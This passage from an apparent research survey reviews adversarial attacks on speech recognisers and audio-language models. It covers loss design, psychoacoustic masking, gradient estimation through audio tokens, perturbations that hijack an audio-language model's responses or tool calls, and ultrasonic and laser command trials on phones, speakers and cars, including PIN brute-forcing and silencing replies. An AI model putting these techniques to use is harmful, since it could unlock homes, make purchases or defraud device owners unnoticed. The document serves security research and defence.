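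The logarithm makes it harder to hide a perturbation. If the sound has amplitude A at some frequency, the feature is log A², whose derivative is 2/A, so a small addition shifts the feature ten times as much where the amplitude is a tenth as large. The features are therefore most sensitive in the quiet parts of a recording, where people are also most likely to notice an addition.

### The optimisation problem

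The sum that the attacker minimises need not penalise the plain size of the perturbation δ. In its general form it is

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α · D(x, δ).

As before, the loss ℓ measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target text y. D can be any measure of how audible the change is, and α is its weight. The attacker can instead minimise the loss alone and put a hard limit on the size of δ. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) limits the square root of the sum of δ's squared samples.

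The attacker solves this problem by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, but she keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the recording instead. She needs a loss because her actual goal, that the transcript equals y, is either met or not, so it provides no gradient for adjusting the recording.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) started with a loose limit on the loudest sample of δ. They tightened it each time they found a solution and stopped when they could find no more. An attacker needs only a δ that produces the target text and is quiet enough, but finding one takes many small steps. One step along the gradient can be enough against an image classifier, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's experiments on speech recognition it caused only arbitrary errors. They attributed this to the strong nonlinearity of MFCC extraction and of the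 recurrent network that follows it.

An attacker who does not know the exact conditions in which her sound will play can minimise the average loss over many possible conditions. Lu and colleagues averaged over thousands of recordings to find a universal perturbation, a single sound that works with speech they had not used. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, averaged over simulated rooms with different echoes. A perturbation that must work in many situations generally has to be louder, and Qin and colleagues found that raising the limit on its amplitude always made it more reliable.

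### Measuring audibility

The simplest choice for D is the size of δ, for example its largest sample. This limit is the same in a pause as in a loud word. According to Qin and colleagues, it leads to a little noise throughout the recording, which people can hear in the quiet passages.

*Hearing the Unspoken* repeats the criticism that limits on the size of the noise match audibility poorly, and uses the signal-to-noise ratio instead. But that ratio is also a size limit, and it doesn't reflect when the noise occurs or at which frequencies.

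Psychoacoustic masking gives a better measure. A loud sound makes weaker sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, so a strong tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a faint one at 1,100 Hz. Qin and colleagues split the original into short overlapping windows and found the strong peaks in each spectrum. Each peak raises the threshold of hearing around it, by an amount that falls off on both sides. Together with the threshold in silence, these curves give a level θₖ for every frequency k, below which a listener should hear nothing. If pₖ is the level of the perturbation at that frequency, also in decibels, the penalty is

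D = average over k of max(pₖ − θₖ, 0).

A perturbation that stays below the masking threshold everywhere incurs no penalty, even if its total energy is large. Minimising this penalty from the start was difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation under an ordinary size limit, then removed that limit and pushed the perturbation below the threshold.

Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3 compression, which uses them to determine what detail can be deleted from music. They scaled down each correction according to how much room remained below the threshold, rather than adding a penalty. They also let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels, because the attack often failed under a strict limit.

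In a listening test by Qin and colleagues, listeners reported noise in 23% of their answers about masked examples, compared with 66% for examples made with only a limit on the perturbation's size and 19% for untouched recordings. The listeners wore headphones, so the test does not show how well masking works in a room, where echoes change both the original recording and the perturbation. The attacker also needs the original in advance to calculate the masking thresholds, which rules out live speech.

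The attacker can also make a change that people hear but do not find suspicious. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) shaped their perturbations to resemble room echo. They penalised differences from a naturally echoing version of the recording, rather than from the original. A listener who knows the original might notice the echo, but would have little reason to suspect a command.

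### Classical and hybrid recognisers

A classical recogniser chooses the words W with the highest P(O | W) · P(W), where O stands for the features. To make it choose particular words, an attacker can pick a sequence of hidden Markov states that corresponds to them, one state per frame, and raise the probability of each frame's features under its state. The Gaussian mixtures that give these probabilities are smooth, so they have derivatives. They are also easy to interpret, because the mean of each Gaussian is a set of feature values that the state matches well. An attacker with the parameters can aim for those values directly.

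Schönherr and colleagues argue that neural networks are easier to attack than Gaussian mixtures because they have far more parameters, which leaves more "blind spots" where the output is wrong. This is plausible, but they attacked only a neural network, so their experiments do not test it. A Gaussian's probability falls quickly as features move away from its mean, but this does not necessarily protect a classical recogniser from strange sounds, because the search only compares paths with each other. A frame that matches every state badly still adds to the score of whichever state matches it least badly.

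The language model can be a real obstacle to an attacker. If P(W) is a thousand times lower for the target than for the best alternative, the acoustic model must score the target more than a thousand times higher. Developers usually weight the two models' scores, which changes the exact ratio required. This obstacle should be greater for unusual sentences than for ordinary commands, which a voice assistant's language model probably rates as likely.

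In a hybrid recogniser, the network gives a probability for every state in every frame. The attacker again chooses a path s₁ to sₜ and minimises

−[log P(s₁ | X) + log P(s₂ | X) + … + log P(sₜ | X)],

where X is the recording. She has a choice of paths, because a path can stay in each state for few frames or many. Schönherr and colleagues chose one by forced alignment, a standard tool in Kaldi, the open-source toolkit that they attacked. It takes the recording and the target text and finds the path for that text that best fits the sound already there. A better fit means that the attacker has to change less, and in their tests it made the attack both more reliable and quieter.

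The attackers' calculation leaves out the language model and the search. Once the network's outputs point clearly enough to the chosen states, the search finds the target words by itself. A component without a usable gradient therefore does not stop an attacker who can control its input.

### End-to-end recognisers

The loss for a CTC network is −log P(y | X), where P(y | X) is the total probability of all the frame sequences, or alignments, that collapse to the target text y. The attacker therefore does not have to choose an alignment, and gradient descent can strengthen whichever one is easiest to produce from the recording.

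The CTC loss can waste effort, though. Suppose that the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also falls when A, B and C become more certain, so the computation changes the sound for those letters too. Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed the alignment that their first solution had produced and switched to a different loss for each frame:

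max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0).

This is zero as soon as the wanted symbol is the most probable. It made the perturbations 7 dB quieter on average, but they worked reliably only with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in every frame. Beam search, which compares several alignments before choosing a phrase, often returned a phrase close to the target but not identical to it. The attacker therefore needs to know both the network's parameters and how the recogniser decodes the network's output.

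CTC also allows transcripts that are faster than anyone could speak. DeepSpeech, the network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, processes 50 frames a second and can output a letter for each, so one second of sound can contain a 50-letter command. Deleting letters is easier than creating them, because the attacker only has to make a blank or a space the most likely output in the right frames. Carlini and Wagner suggest that longer recordings seemed easier to alter partly because they contain more letters to choose from, and the attacker can delete those she doesn't need.

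The loss for an encoder-decoder is also −log P(y | X), but the probability is a product over tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones. A single early error can therefore spoil the rest of the sentence. Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, exploited this by computing perturbations for a few tokens at a time instead of the whole sentence. They aimed only to cause errors. Because they altered the features instead of the sound, their experiments do not show whether a playable recording would have the same effect. Their recogniser combined a CTC output with an attention decoder. An attacker can add up perturbations computed from both losses in such a system, although a perturbation that works against the decoder may not work against the CTC output.

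The decoder also controls which parts of the recording it attends to and when the transcript ends. Lu and colleagues searched for a four-second sound that would make a recogniser transcribe any recording as a short phrase such as "thank you". They built an encoder-decoder, a transducer and a CTC network around nearly the same encoder. In the encoder-decoder, the sound drew almost all the attention to the first few seconds. The decoder output the target phrase and then the end-of-sentence token, so the remaining speech never appeared in the transcript.

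Neither a transducer nor a CTC network can stop early in this way, because both step through every frame. Like CTC, the transducer has a loss that sums over alignments, but each symbol it outputs also depends on the letters already output. When Lu and colleagues mixed four seconds of noise into the start of a longer recording, the transducer usually still transcribed the clean speech that followed. It failed more often when they placed the noise before the speech, and the length of the speech then made little difference. They suspect that the noise puts the prediction network, which keeps track of earlier letters, into a bad state that persists.

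The CTC network resisted both versions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its independence assumption, under which no symbol depends on any other. This explanation is incomplete, because the symbols are independent only given the encoder's vectors, and their encoder can combine information from distant frames. Noise at the beginning could therefore, in principle, affect much later words.

A streaming transducer's encoder runs from left to right, so a sound cannot change words the device has already output. The attacker must play it before or during the words she wants to change. If she is reacting to a live speaker, her noise also makes it harder for her to hear the next words. *Hearing the Unspoken* addresses this by using a language model to predict those words from the transcript so far. The attack is designed only to cause errors and mainly targets a CTC network, so the results do not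 show how well it would work against a transducer.

### Audio-language models and discrete tokens

An audio-language model also produces its answer one token at a time, so the attacker can use the same loss as against an encoder-decoder, with a target response in place of the transcript. That response may be a refusal, a false statement or a tool call. But the model also receives a request from the user, and an attacker who controls only a recording that the user plays or uploads cannot see that request. Chen, Wang and colleagues minimised the average loss over a set of sample requests, hoping that the sound would also work with other requests.

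The decoder in an ordinary encoder-decoder divides its attention among parts of one recording, whereas in an audio-language model the request and the developer's instructions also compete for attention. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the model gave more attention to the recording when their attack worked and more to the request when it failed, so they added a term to the loss that penalises the perturbation whenever the recording's share of attention falls below a minimum. Attacks computed this way worked better with new requests, which suggests that attention to the recording helped the attacks succeed.

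Controlling the model's response avoids the problems of two simpler methods. Mixing a spoken instruction into the recording works only with models that follow spoken instructions, and people can hear the instruction. Matching the recording's internal vectors to those of a written instruction is unreliable, because the model represents sound and text differently. A controlled response can itself contain an instruction, which the model may then follow as if it came from the user.

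Models that turn sound into discrete tokens are harder to optimise against. For each vector from the audio encoder, such a model finds the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and passes on only that entry's number. A small change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. When the vector crosses the boundary to another entry, the token changes suddenly. An attacker using ordinary gradient descent cannot tell where that boundary is.

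An attacker can estimate the missing gradient. Chen, Wang and colleagues used the real token when they ran the model, but when they calculated the gradient they replaced the hard choice with a mixture of all the entries, weighted towards the nearer ones. The mixture changes smoothly with the sound, so its gradient shows which way to change the sound. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner had used a simpler version to make perturbations survive MP3 compression. They calculated the gradient as if the compression did nothing, and although the individual steps were often wrong, their average was useful. The perturbations made this way were about 15 dB louder than those not designed to survive compression.

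Tokens give some protection, since a change too small to cross a boundary has no effect. The size of the vocabulary also seems to matter. The attack was much less successful against SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, than against two models with more than 16,300. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker being able to express fewer sounds. However, SpeechGPT was the only model with such a small vocabulary, and it differs from the others in other ways too. A smaller vocabulary also preserves less of the user's voice, so developers may not want to use one for security alone.

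### Joint training and the attack surface

Researchers often describe integrated models as having a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can interfere. Chen, Wang and colleagues make this claim about audio-language models, but their comparison is with language models that accept only text. Any voice-controlled device accepts sound, so the comparison does not show that an integrated model is easier to attack than a chain of separate ones.

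A white-box attacker benefits from an unbroken path of derivatives from the sound to the output. Joint training usually produces such a path but isn't required for one. Schönherr and colleagues built most of one by joining hand-designed feature extraction to a separately trained network. Many audio-language models also combine parts from different training runs, and an attacker can calculate gradients through all of them if the connections are continuous. In a hybrid recogniser the path ends at the state probabilities, but the integrated design of an audio-language model can extend it to a tool call, so that one loss covers everything from the sound to the action.

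Separate modules give an attacker more points of entry. The 2021 study by Chen and colleagues divides a recogniser and its surroundings into six: the path through the air, the microphone and its electronics, pre-processing, the acoustic model, the language model and language understanding. It classifies each attack by the module whose weakness it exploits. A perturbation played in a room has to survive the first three modules, but it counts as an attack on the acoustic model because it exploits a weakness there. Most of the attacks in the study are of this kind. Few target language models or language understanding, which the study attributes to the lack of usable gradients in most of these modules.

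An assistant built from separate modules can also be attacked without perturbing audio or knowing anything about the acoustic model. Alexa, for example, runs third-party applications called skills, which users open by name. An attacker can publish a skill whose name sounds like that of a legitimate one, and some users will open it by mistake. Replacing the modules with one network would remove the transcript that passes between them, but a model that selects tools by spoken name could still confuse two similar names.

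A black-box attacker cannot calculate gradients through either design. She can instead use a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a sound, keeps the versions that bring the output closer to her target and combines them. A provider can make this harder without retraining the model by limiting what the service reveals and how many attempts it allows.

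## Trials of inaudible commands on commercial devices

Researchers have tried inaudible commands on ordinary phones, smart speakers and cars. They play the signal, then read the transcript on the screen or check whether the device carries out the command.

Most of the figures come from five trials. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues attacked 16 device models with ultrasound, including several iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi Q3. That year, Song and Mittal tested only an Android phone and an Echo, but repeated each attack 50 times. In *SurfingAttack* (2020), Yan, Liu and colleagues sent ultrasound through tabletops to 17 phones and controlled 15. Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at 17 devices and controlled them all. In the newest trial, from 2025, Ning and colleagues used ultrasound against 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot.

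| Trial | Device | Test | Waking | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2017, ultrasound in air | iPhone 4s | Greatest distance | 1.10 m | 1.75 m |
| | Apple Watch | Greatest distance | 1.64 m | 1.11 m |
| | Amazon Echo | Greatest distance | 1.65 m | 1.65 m |
| | iPhone 6 Plus | Greatest distance | 0.02 m | Failed |
| | Audi Q3 | Greatest distance | Not tested | 0.10 m |
| Song and Mittal, 2017, ultrasound in air | Android phone | 50 attempts at 3 m | Not separated | 100% |
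| | Amazon Echo | 50 attempts at 2 m | Not separated | 80% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2020, ultrasound through a table | Google Pixel | 20 attempts at 0.3 m in loud noise | 100% | 80% |
| | Google Pixel | 9.1 m along an aluminium sheet | Not separated | 100% |
| Sugawara and colleagues, 2020, laser | Google Home | Greatest distance, 5 mW | Not separated | 110 m or more |
| | Samsung Galaxy S9 | Greatest distance, 60 mW | Not separated | 5 m |
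| Ning and colleagues, 2025, ultrasound in air | iPhone 14 Pro | 30 attempts at 9.2 m | Not separated | 90% |
| | All 12 devices | 30 attempts each, 8.85 m on average | Not separated | 76% on average |

Where the table has "not separated", the wake word and the command counted as a single attempt.

The distances are not directly comparable because each group defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues required every word of the transcript to be correct. Sugawara and colleagues required each of four commands to succeed three times in a row. A device that recognised 80% of commands would pass that test about one time in fifteen, so their distances are conservative. In most of their range tests, Ning and colleagues counted any distance at which more than half of the attempts worked.

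The percentages are also uncertain because they come from small numbers of attempts. The 80% for the Pixel means 16 successes out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. Song and Mittal's 40 successes out of 50 on the Echo give a narrower range of roughly 66% to 90%.

Some of the trials came closer to real conditions than others. Zhang and colleagues mostly used laboratory equipment on a bench. When they sent the signal from a phone instead, it had to be within 2 cm of an Apple Watch, or within 27 cm with a small amplifier and ultrasonic emitter. Ning and colleagues built a device that fits in a travel bag. It reached phones held by people walking at 1 metre per second from 6.2 metres on average, and phones in the pockets of people walking briskly from 4.1 metres. Sugawara and colleagues used a laser in a bell tower to control a Google Home on a windowsill 75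 metres away, through closed double glazing.

### Waking the device and giving the command

In noise, a wake word was easier to get across than a command, as one would expect of a short, fixed phrase. When Zhang and colleagues played recorded street noise, "Hey Siri" woke their Apple Watch in 90% of attempts, but "Turn on airplane mode" succeeded in only 30%. They explain that a longer command contains more words that can be misrecognised. The attack on the Pixel on a table worked much better in equally loud noise, perhaps because the ultrasound reached the phone through the table instead of the air, but the device and command were also different.

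Eight of the devices that Zhang and colleagues tested responded to wake phrases from further away than to commands, while six others responded to commands from further away. A Lenovo laptop running Microsoft's Cortana accepted commands from 58 cm once somebody had activated it by hand, but woke to ultrasound only from 8 cm. Different software often handles the two steps, so a signal that is clear enough for one may not be clear enough for the other. An attacker who needs both is limited to the shorter distance.

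In some trials, the device woke but carried out no commands. The iPhone 6 Plus responded to "Hey Siri" from 2 cm but carried out none of the commands. On a fibreboard table, a Galaxy S7 woke with the emitter 48 cm away, but Yan and colleagues could not get a command through. Waking a phone on a table can also disrupt the attack, because many phones vibrate briefly when they wake, which may weaken their contact with the surface.

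The wording of a command also matters. The recogniser has to get every digit right to call a ten-digit number, whereas "airplane" alone may be enough to switch on airplane mode. Sugawara and colleagues sent four commands to a Google Home Mini ten times each. At 20 metres almost all of them worked, and at 27 metres none did. At 25 metres "Open the garage door" worked all ten times and "Purchase a laser pointer" never did, so the words evidently matter a good deal near the limit of the range. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the sounds in a command mattered less than factors such as the focus of the beam.

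The language of a command seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues tried a wake phrase and two commands in English, Chinese, French, German and Spanish, ten times each, on an Apple Watch 20 cm away. Each phrase succeeded in at least 96% of attempts, averaged over the five languages.

Yan and colleagues dictated a text message to a phone by ultrasound while people talked nearby. When the conversation was loud enough, the phone almost always added some of it to the end of the message. With other kinds of command, Google Assistant ignored the extra words.

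### Voice matching and PINs

Zhang and colleagues tested the speaker check on the wake word by training Siri on an iPhone 4s with one synthetic voice and trying 89 others. Of these, 35 woke the phone, so an attacker choosing voices at random would need two or three attempts on average. All 89 could give a command once the phone was awake. The researchers also woke the phone with a "Hey Siri" spliced together from the words "he", "cake", "city" and "carry".

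The "owner" in that experiment was a synthetic voice, and other synthetic voices may resemble it more than they would a person's voice. Sugawara and colleagues used a woman's real voice. They trained two Android phones, an iPhone and an iPad to recognise her, and for each device they found a match among the 18 English voices of an online speech synthesiser. After the synthetic wake word, a man's voice gave the command, and the attack worked with the same laser power and from the same distances as before. This is stronger evidence that the check was weak, although it covers only one owner.

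In 2025 Ning and colleagues synthesised the owner's voice from samples, assuming that an attacker could find some in public recordings. Their 76% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can already match the owner's voice.

The smart speakers that Sugawara and colleagues tested were even less resistant, and by default accepted commands in any voice. Even with voice recognition switched on, Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by a stranger but still accepted the stranger's commands to unlock doors. Their makers used the feature mainly to personalise answers for members of a household.

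Some door locks and alarms also required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it sent the user to a phone app. Google Assistant left PIN checking to the lock's maker, and one popular August lock set no limit on guesses. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that spoke one PIN after another in a synthetic voice. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so the program could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in 36 hours, and the door opened when it reached the right PIN. An attacker could often avoid the PIN by telling the assistant to open the garage door instead.

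Cars were exposed in a similar way if their owners had linked them to a voice assistant. The researchers could use an unofficial Tesla add-on to locate and unlock the car without a PIN, but they could not start it without the key nearby. Ford required a PIN but did not limit the number of guesses. Once the researchers had guessed it, they could unlock the car and start its engine, which stopped as soon as they shifted out of Park. These attacks went through the owner's Google account, so the car could be anywhere. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had to place their emitter within 10 cm to reach the Audi's own microphone.

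### Spoken replies

An assistant's spoken reply may reveal an inaudible command. Researchers dealt with this by first commanding the assistant to lower the volume. Yan and colleagues then measured how far a Pixel's replies carried. In a quiet laboratory, replies at the three lowest volume settings were quieter than the background noise beyond about 50 cm. At the lowest setting, this distance was about 25 cm.

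A microphone hidden under the table could still pick up the phone's quiet replies, so Yan and colleagues could hold whole conversations with the phone. They had it read out a text message containing a login code. In another demonstration, they made it call a friend of the owner and used a synthetic copy of the owner's voice to ask the friend for a door code. Five volunteers from the laboratory, acting as victims, heard and felt nothing while the attack operated their phones, but they were not looking at the screens.

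Smart speakers varied more. Sugawara and colleagues could silence a few completely and make others barely audible, and Amazon's whisper mode made an Echo answer very softly. The researchers found no way to hide the indicator lights, which come on when a device wakes.

Ning and colleagues made the volume command part of a full sequence that also confirmed the attack had worked and then restored the old volume. They sent every command five times. If each attempt had an independent 76% chance of success, all five would fail less than one time in a thousand. In 50 runs of the full sequence, however, every type of command failed once, and three runs failed in total. Failures may therefore come in groups, as they would if a badly aimed beam spoiled all five attempts.

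Lowering the volume is more awkward in the near-ultrasound attack of Xia, Chen and Xu, because the victim's own loudspeaker can play the command. Turning it down would also weaken the attacker's next command, unless the assistant has a separate volume setting for its replies.

### Why devices differ

Much of the variation comes from the hardware. In the 2017 trial, iPhones running Siri woke at distances ranging from 2 cm to 110 cm. In the laser trial, devices running Alexa needed between 1 and 29 milliwatts of light. A Google Home needed half a milliwatt, while a Google Home Mini, which has cloth over its microphone openings, needed 16. Covers, openings and the position of the microphone inside the case all affect how much of the signal gets in.

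The attacker's equipment matters as well. Song and Mittal reached their phone from further away than their Echo and attributed the difference to the Echo's plastic-covered microphone. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, however, the Echo accepted commands from 1.65 metres, while a Nexus 5X, the model Song and Mittal used for their demonstration, accepted them only from 6 cm. The Nexus responded to only one of the carrier frequencies that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a different emitter and frequency could easily reverse the order. A short range in one trial therefore doesn't prove that a device is safe.

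Yan and colleagues investigated why they couldn't control two phones, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. They installed the same version of Android on the Samsung and on a Xiaomi phone that they had already controlled, but the commands still worked only on the Xiaomi. The Samsung's recording of the ultrasonic command was very faint, and both of the resistant phones have curved backs. The researchers concluded that the body of the phone probably dampened the vibration. That explanation is convincing for these two phones on a table, but the tests don't show how much a different recogniser would have changed the result.

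Isolating the recogniser's effect requires testing different recognisers on the same hardware. On one iPhone SE, Siri accepted ultrasonic commands from up to 30 cm away, and the voice search in Google's Chrome browser from up to 16 cm. On a second iPhone SE with a slightly newer version of iOS, however, Siri accepted them only up to 21 cm. Siri's range thus differed by 9 cm between two phones of the same model, compared with a difference of 14 cm between the two recognisers on one phone. The gap between recognisers may be real, but a test on a single phone cannot establish its size.

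Facebook's Portal Mini gives a clearer result. It needed six times as much light for "Hey Portal" as for "Alexa", and its Portal assistant never recognised the word "laser", which Alexa recognised through the same microphone. But the wake words were different, and one may be easier to detect. The assistants may also differ in how they reduce noise or combine the signals of several microphones. These steps belong to the front end, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the recogniser's model.

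The architecture of that model is also unknown. The studies name products such as Siri and Alexa and list the operating system version, but these details do not identify the recogniser. The maker could replace a recogniser on its servers without visibly changing the phone, so someone who repeated the 2017 trial on the same phone a year later might have been testing a different network.

A cleaner experiment would save what the microphone recorded and give the same file to several recognisers of known design. Yan and colleagues recorded ultrasonic wake words and played them back to the phones' assistants, but they did this to check the quality of the recordings and did not compare recognisers. Unless several recognisers are tested on the same recording, a failed attack could mean either that the microphone produced no usable speech or that the recogniser could not understand it.

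### The record outside the laboratory

The known incidents in people's homes involved audible commands. After Burger King's 2017 advertisement made Google Home speakers read out the Wikipedia article on the Whopper, pranksters edited the article. One called the burger the "worst hamburger product" and another added cyanide to the ingredients, as Liu and colleagues recount. A television presenter's joke also made Amazon Echo speakers in viewers' homes try to order a $160 dollhouse.

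These incidents show that a single broadcast can reach many devices at once. They are weaker evidence about inaudible commands, because a broadcaster's equipment may remove ultrasound before the signal reaches the home.

The trials document no malicious use, since the stolen login code, the fraudulent call and the unlocked doors were all demonstrations by researchers. Malicious attacks are therefore unlikely to be both common and costly, because owners would notice unexplained purchases or missing money, and some would complain. Thieves and fraudsters also have simpler methods that don't require aiming a beam at a microphone.

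The lack of reports does not show that nobody has used an inaudible command. An attack leaves a transcript in the owner's account, which Sugawara and colleagues used to check whether speakers without screens had understood their commands. But the transcript looks the same whether the command came from a laser, a television or a child, so an owner who finds "open the garage door" in the list has little reason to suspect ultrasound. Ning and colleagues also report that they could erase the record of calls and text messages after an attack. To find real cases, investigators would have to examine stored audio for the traces that demodulation leaves, and only the companies are likely to hold enough of it.

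The public catalogue of security vulnerabilities lists near-ultrasonic commands to Amazon's Echo Dot as CVE-2023-33248. The existence of an entry shows only that somebody has reported a weakness, not whether anyone has exploited it or whether the maker has fixed it.

Manufacturers have known about these attacks for years. Before publishing, Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, August, Ford, Tesla and the microphone maker Analog Devices. They stayed in contact with the companies' security teams and two US government bodies, and made the attack public on an agreed date, 4 November 2019. Software changes alone can fix some of the weaknesses they found, such as unlimited PIN guesses. No update can stop an existing microphone from responding to light or ultrasound, although software might be able to reject the resulting recording.

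### Older results and newer devices

Most of the evidence concerns products that are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested iPhones running iOS 9 and 10 and other devices running Android 6 and 7. Several of the assistants, such as Google Now and Samsung's S Voice, have since been replaced. The phones in the tabletop trial ran Android 7 to 10 or iOS 10 to 12. The laser trial included phones such as the iPhone XR and Google Pixel 2, and speakers such as the second- and third-generation Echo Dot.

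The 2025 trial shows that ultrasonic commands still worked on phones newer than that generation. Ning and colleagues tested four iPhones, from the iPhone 12 to the 14 Pro, with iOS 16 and 17. Of all 12 devices in the trial, the attack worked best on the 14 Pro, the newest of the iPhones. Any changes Apple had made since 2017 had not blocked the attack on those phones. The emitter was far better than earlier ones, so the greater distances don't mean that newer phones are more vulnerable. Without the metamaterial in front of it, the same loudspeaker array reached only 2.72 metres on average.

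Even this trial partly tested older equipment, including a Galaxy S7 with Android 8 and a Pixel 2 with Android 10. The assistants were Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese products, Xiaomi's XiaoAI and Huawei's Xiaoyi, and the study doesn't report what kind of recogniser each used. Its success rates therefore cannot be applied to assistants built on audio-language models, which might interpret a distorted command better or ask the user to confirm it.

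The evidence on laser attacks is less up to date. Cyr and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that commercial microphones still turn laser light into a signal, but they tested the microphones without an assistant. The findings of weak voice matching and unlimited PIN guesses date from 2019, and the makers may have changed both since then.

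## Laboratory attacks on classical and hybrid recognisers

Open-source recognisers let researchers test attacks on a known architecture. Between 2016 and 2019 they particularly targeted CMU Sphinx, a classical recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, and hybrid recognisers built with Kaldi. However, the work began with a commercial service.

### Commands rebuilt from features

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) attacked Google Now, Google's voice assistant at the time. The title is a phrase that the assistant often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers computed MFCCs from a recorded command, using coarser settings than usual, and turned them back into sound that people found hard to understand. They submitted many versions to Google's speech service and found settings at which it could still transcribe the command. Two of the researchers then listened to about 500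 candidates each and picked 105, and online listeners helped narrow these down.

All five final commands worked on a Samsung phone 30 cm from the loudspeakers. More than 95% of online listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly. The typical transcript of the mangled version differed from the command as much as a blank answer would, and attempts included "cookie coo coo" and "ok cocoa". Longer commands were easier to understand because people could guess from context. More listeners recognised "Facebook" than "xkcd", a less popular website. Since the researchers had favoured sounds that listeners found difficult, new listeners might have done somewhat better.

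In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) repeated the attack on an Android phone and an iPhone running Google Now, from about 3 metres away and with recorded background noise. They played each version 40 times and had online listeners transcribe it. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript meant the same as the command.

| Command | Version | Phones recognised it | Listeners understood it |
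|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | Normal | 90% | 89% |
| | Obfuscated | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Normal | 75% | 69% |
| | Obfuscated | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | Normal | 90% | 87% |
| | Obfuscated | 40% | 94% |

The wake phrase was an almost ideal result for an attacker, but "Call 911" worked in fewer than half of the attempts, and nearly every listener understood the words. The researchers had thought this version unintelligible, and they suggest that Americans may have been ready to hear the phrase because they know it so well. An attacker could avoid this mistake by testing candidate versions on more people first. Distance was a firmer limit, since the phones detected no speech from beyond 3.5 metres.

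Neither experiment provides much evidence about classical recognisers, because both groups treated Google's recogniser as a black box and Google had updated it shortly before the second experiment.

### The white-box attack on Sphinx

In their attack on Sphinx, Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the recogniser. Sphinx models each hidden Markov state as a mixture of eight Gaussians over 39 features, and the attacker knows the mean, spread and weight of every Gaussian, as well as the dictionary that breaks words into speech sounds.

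The researchers first used this knowledge to reproduce the MFCCs of a spoken command more exactly. The resulting commands were no harder for people to understand than the black-box ones, presumably because features copied from a voice keep much of what makes it intelligible. They then replaced the recording with a sequence of hidden Markov states representing the command, picked a Gaussian for each state and searched for a sound with features close to that Gaussian's mean.

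They also made the command very short. A speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames, but they aimed for four and added more only where Sphinx failed to recognise a word. A hidden Markov model can still recognise speech this fast, but people find it hard to follow. "Okay Google, take a picture" lasted 101 frames, or about one second.

The commands worked as audio files but failed when a loudspeaker played them. The search had produced sharp spikes in the waveform that a loudspeaker's membrane could not reproduce. Penalising the spikes helped, as did modelling how the loudspeaker changed the features, but Sphinx still failed to recognise the recordings. The researchers finally included the loudspeaker in the search by playing and recording each candidate, measuring how much its features had changed and correcting for the difference. Producing the one-second command took 32 hours.

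Sphinx recognised that command in 82 of 100 playbacks from half a metre away, in a room with almost no background noise. All 100 playbacks used one file, fitted to one loudspeaker, so the 82% measures the reliability of that file, not of the method in general. An attacker can reuse the file on the same loudspeaker, which makes the long computation less of an obstacle.

The researchers judged that only one of 377 listeners' transcripts of the obfuscated commands had the same meaning as the command, compared with 74% for ordinary speech. By a more lenient measure, which required only half of the speech sounds to be right, listeners understood 10% of the obfuscated commands and 97% of the normal ones. In a second test, an obfuscated phrase came between two spoken ones, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most evidently did not take it for speech. The commands were still audible,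 and sounded similar to white noise.

A listener who fails to transcribe a hidden voice command may still have heard more than noise. Lepori and Firestone (2020), who studied this problem in five experiments on such commands, point out that people often cannot report everything they perceive, whereas researchers can read a machine's output directly. Comparisons that ignore this difference can misjudge how much human and machine perception overlap. The difference also matters to an attacker, because a phone's owner who cannot make out the words may still sense that something is speaking and look at the phone.

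### Commands in songs

Carlini and colleagues left open whether a working command could sound like music. Two years later, in *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs. They attacked a ready-made hybrid recogniser from the Kaldi project. They ran a spoken command through its neural network and noted the most probable state in each frame. Then they used gradient descent to change a song until the network produced nearly the same sequence of states. As in the attack on Sphinx, they shortened the command by removing repeated frames.

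The researchers used 12 commands and 26 songs. When they gave Kaldi the altered songs directly as files, it recognised every word of every command. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged between 14 and 18.6 dB, depending on the command, so the perturbation had at most 4% of the song's energy. Each command took one to two hours to compute on a graphics processor. The researchers report "over 200" altered songs, although 12 commands in 26 songs would make 312, so the perfect score may not cover every combination.

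For the over-the-air test, the researchers added random noise during the search so that the command would work through different loudspeakers. They played the songs in a meeting room, recorded them with an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. With the best of three loudspeakers, Kaldi recognised 90% of the words in one command and 96% in the other. With a laptop's loudspeaker, it recognised 82% and 60%.

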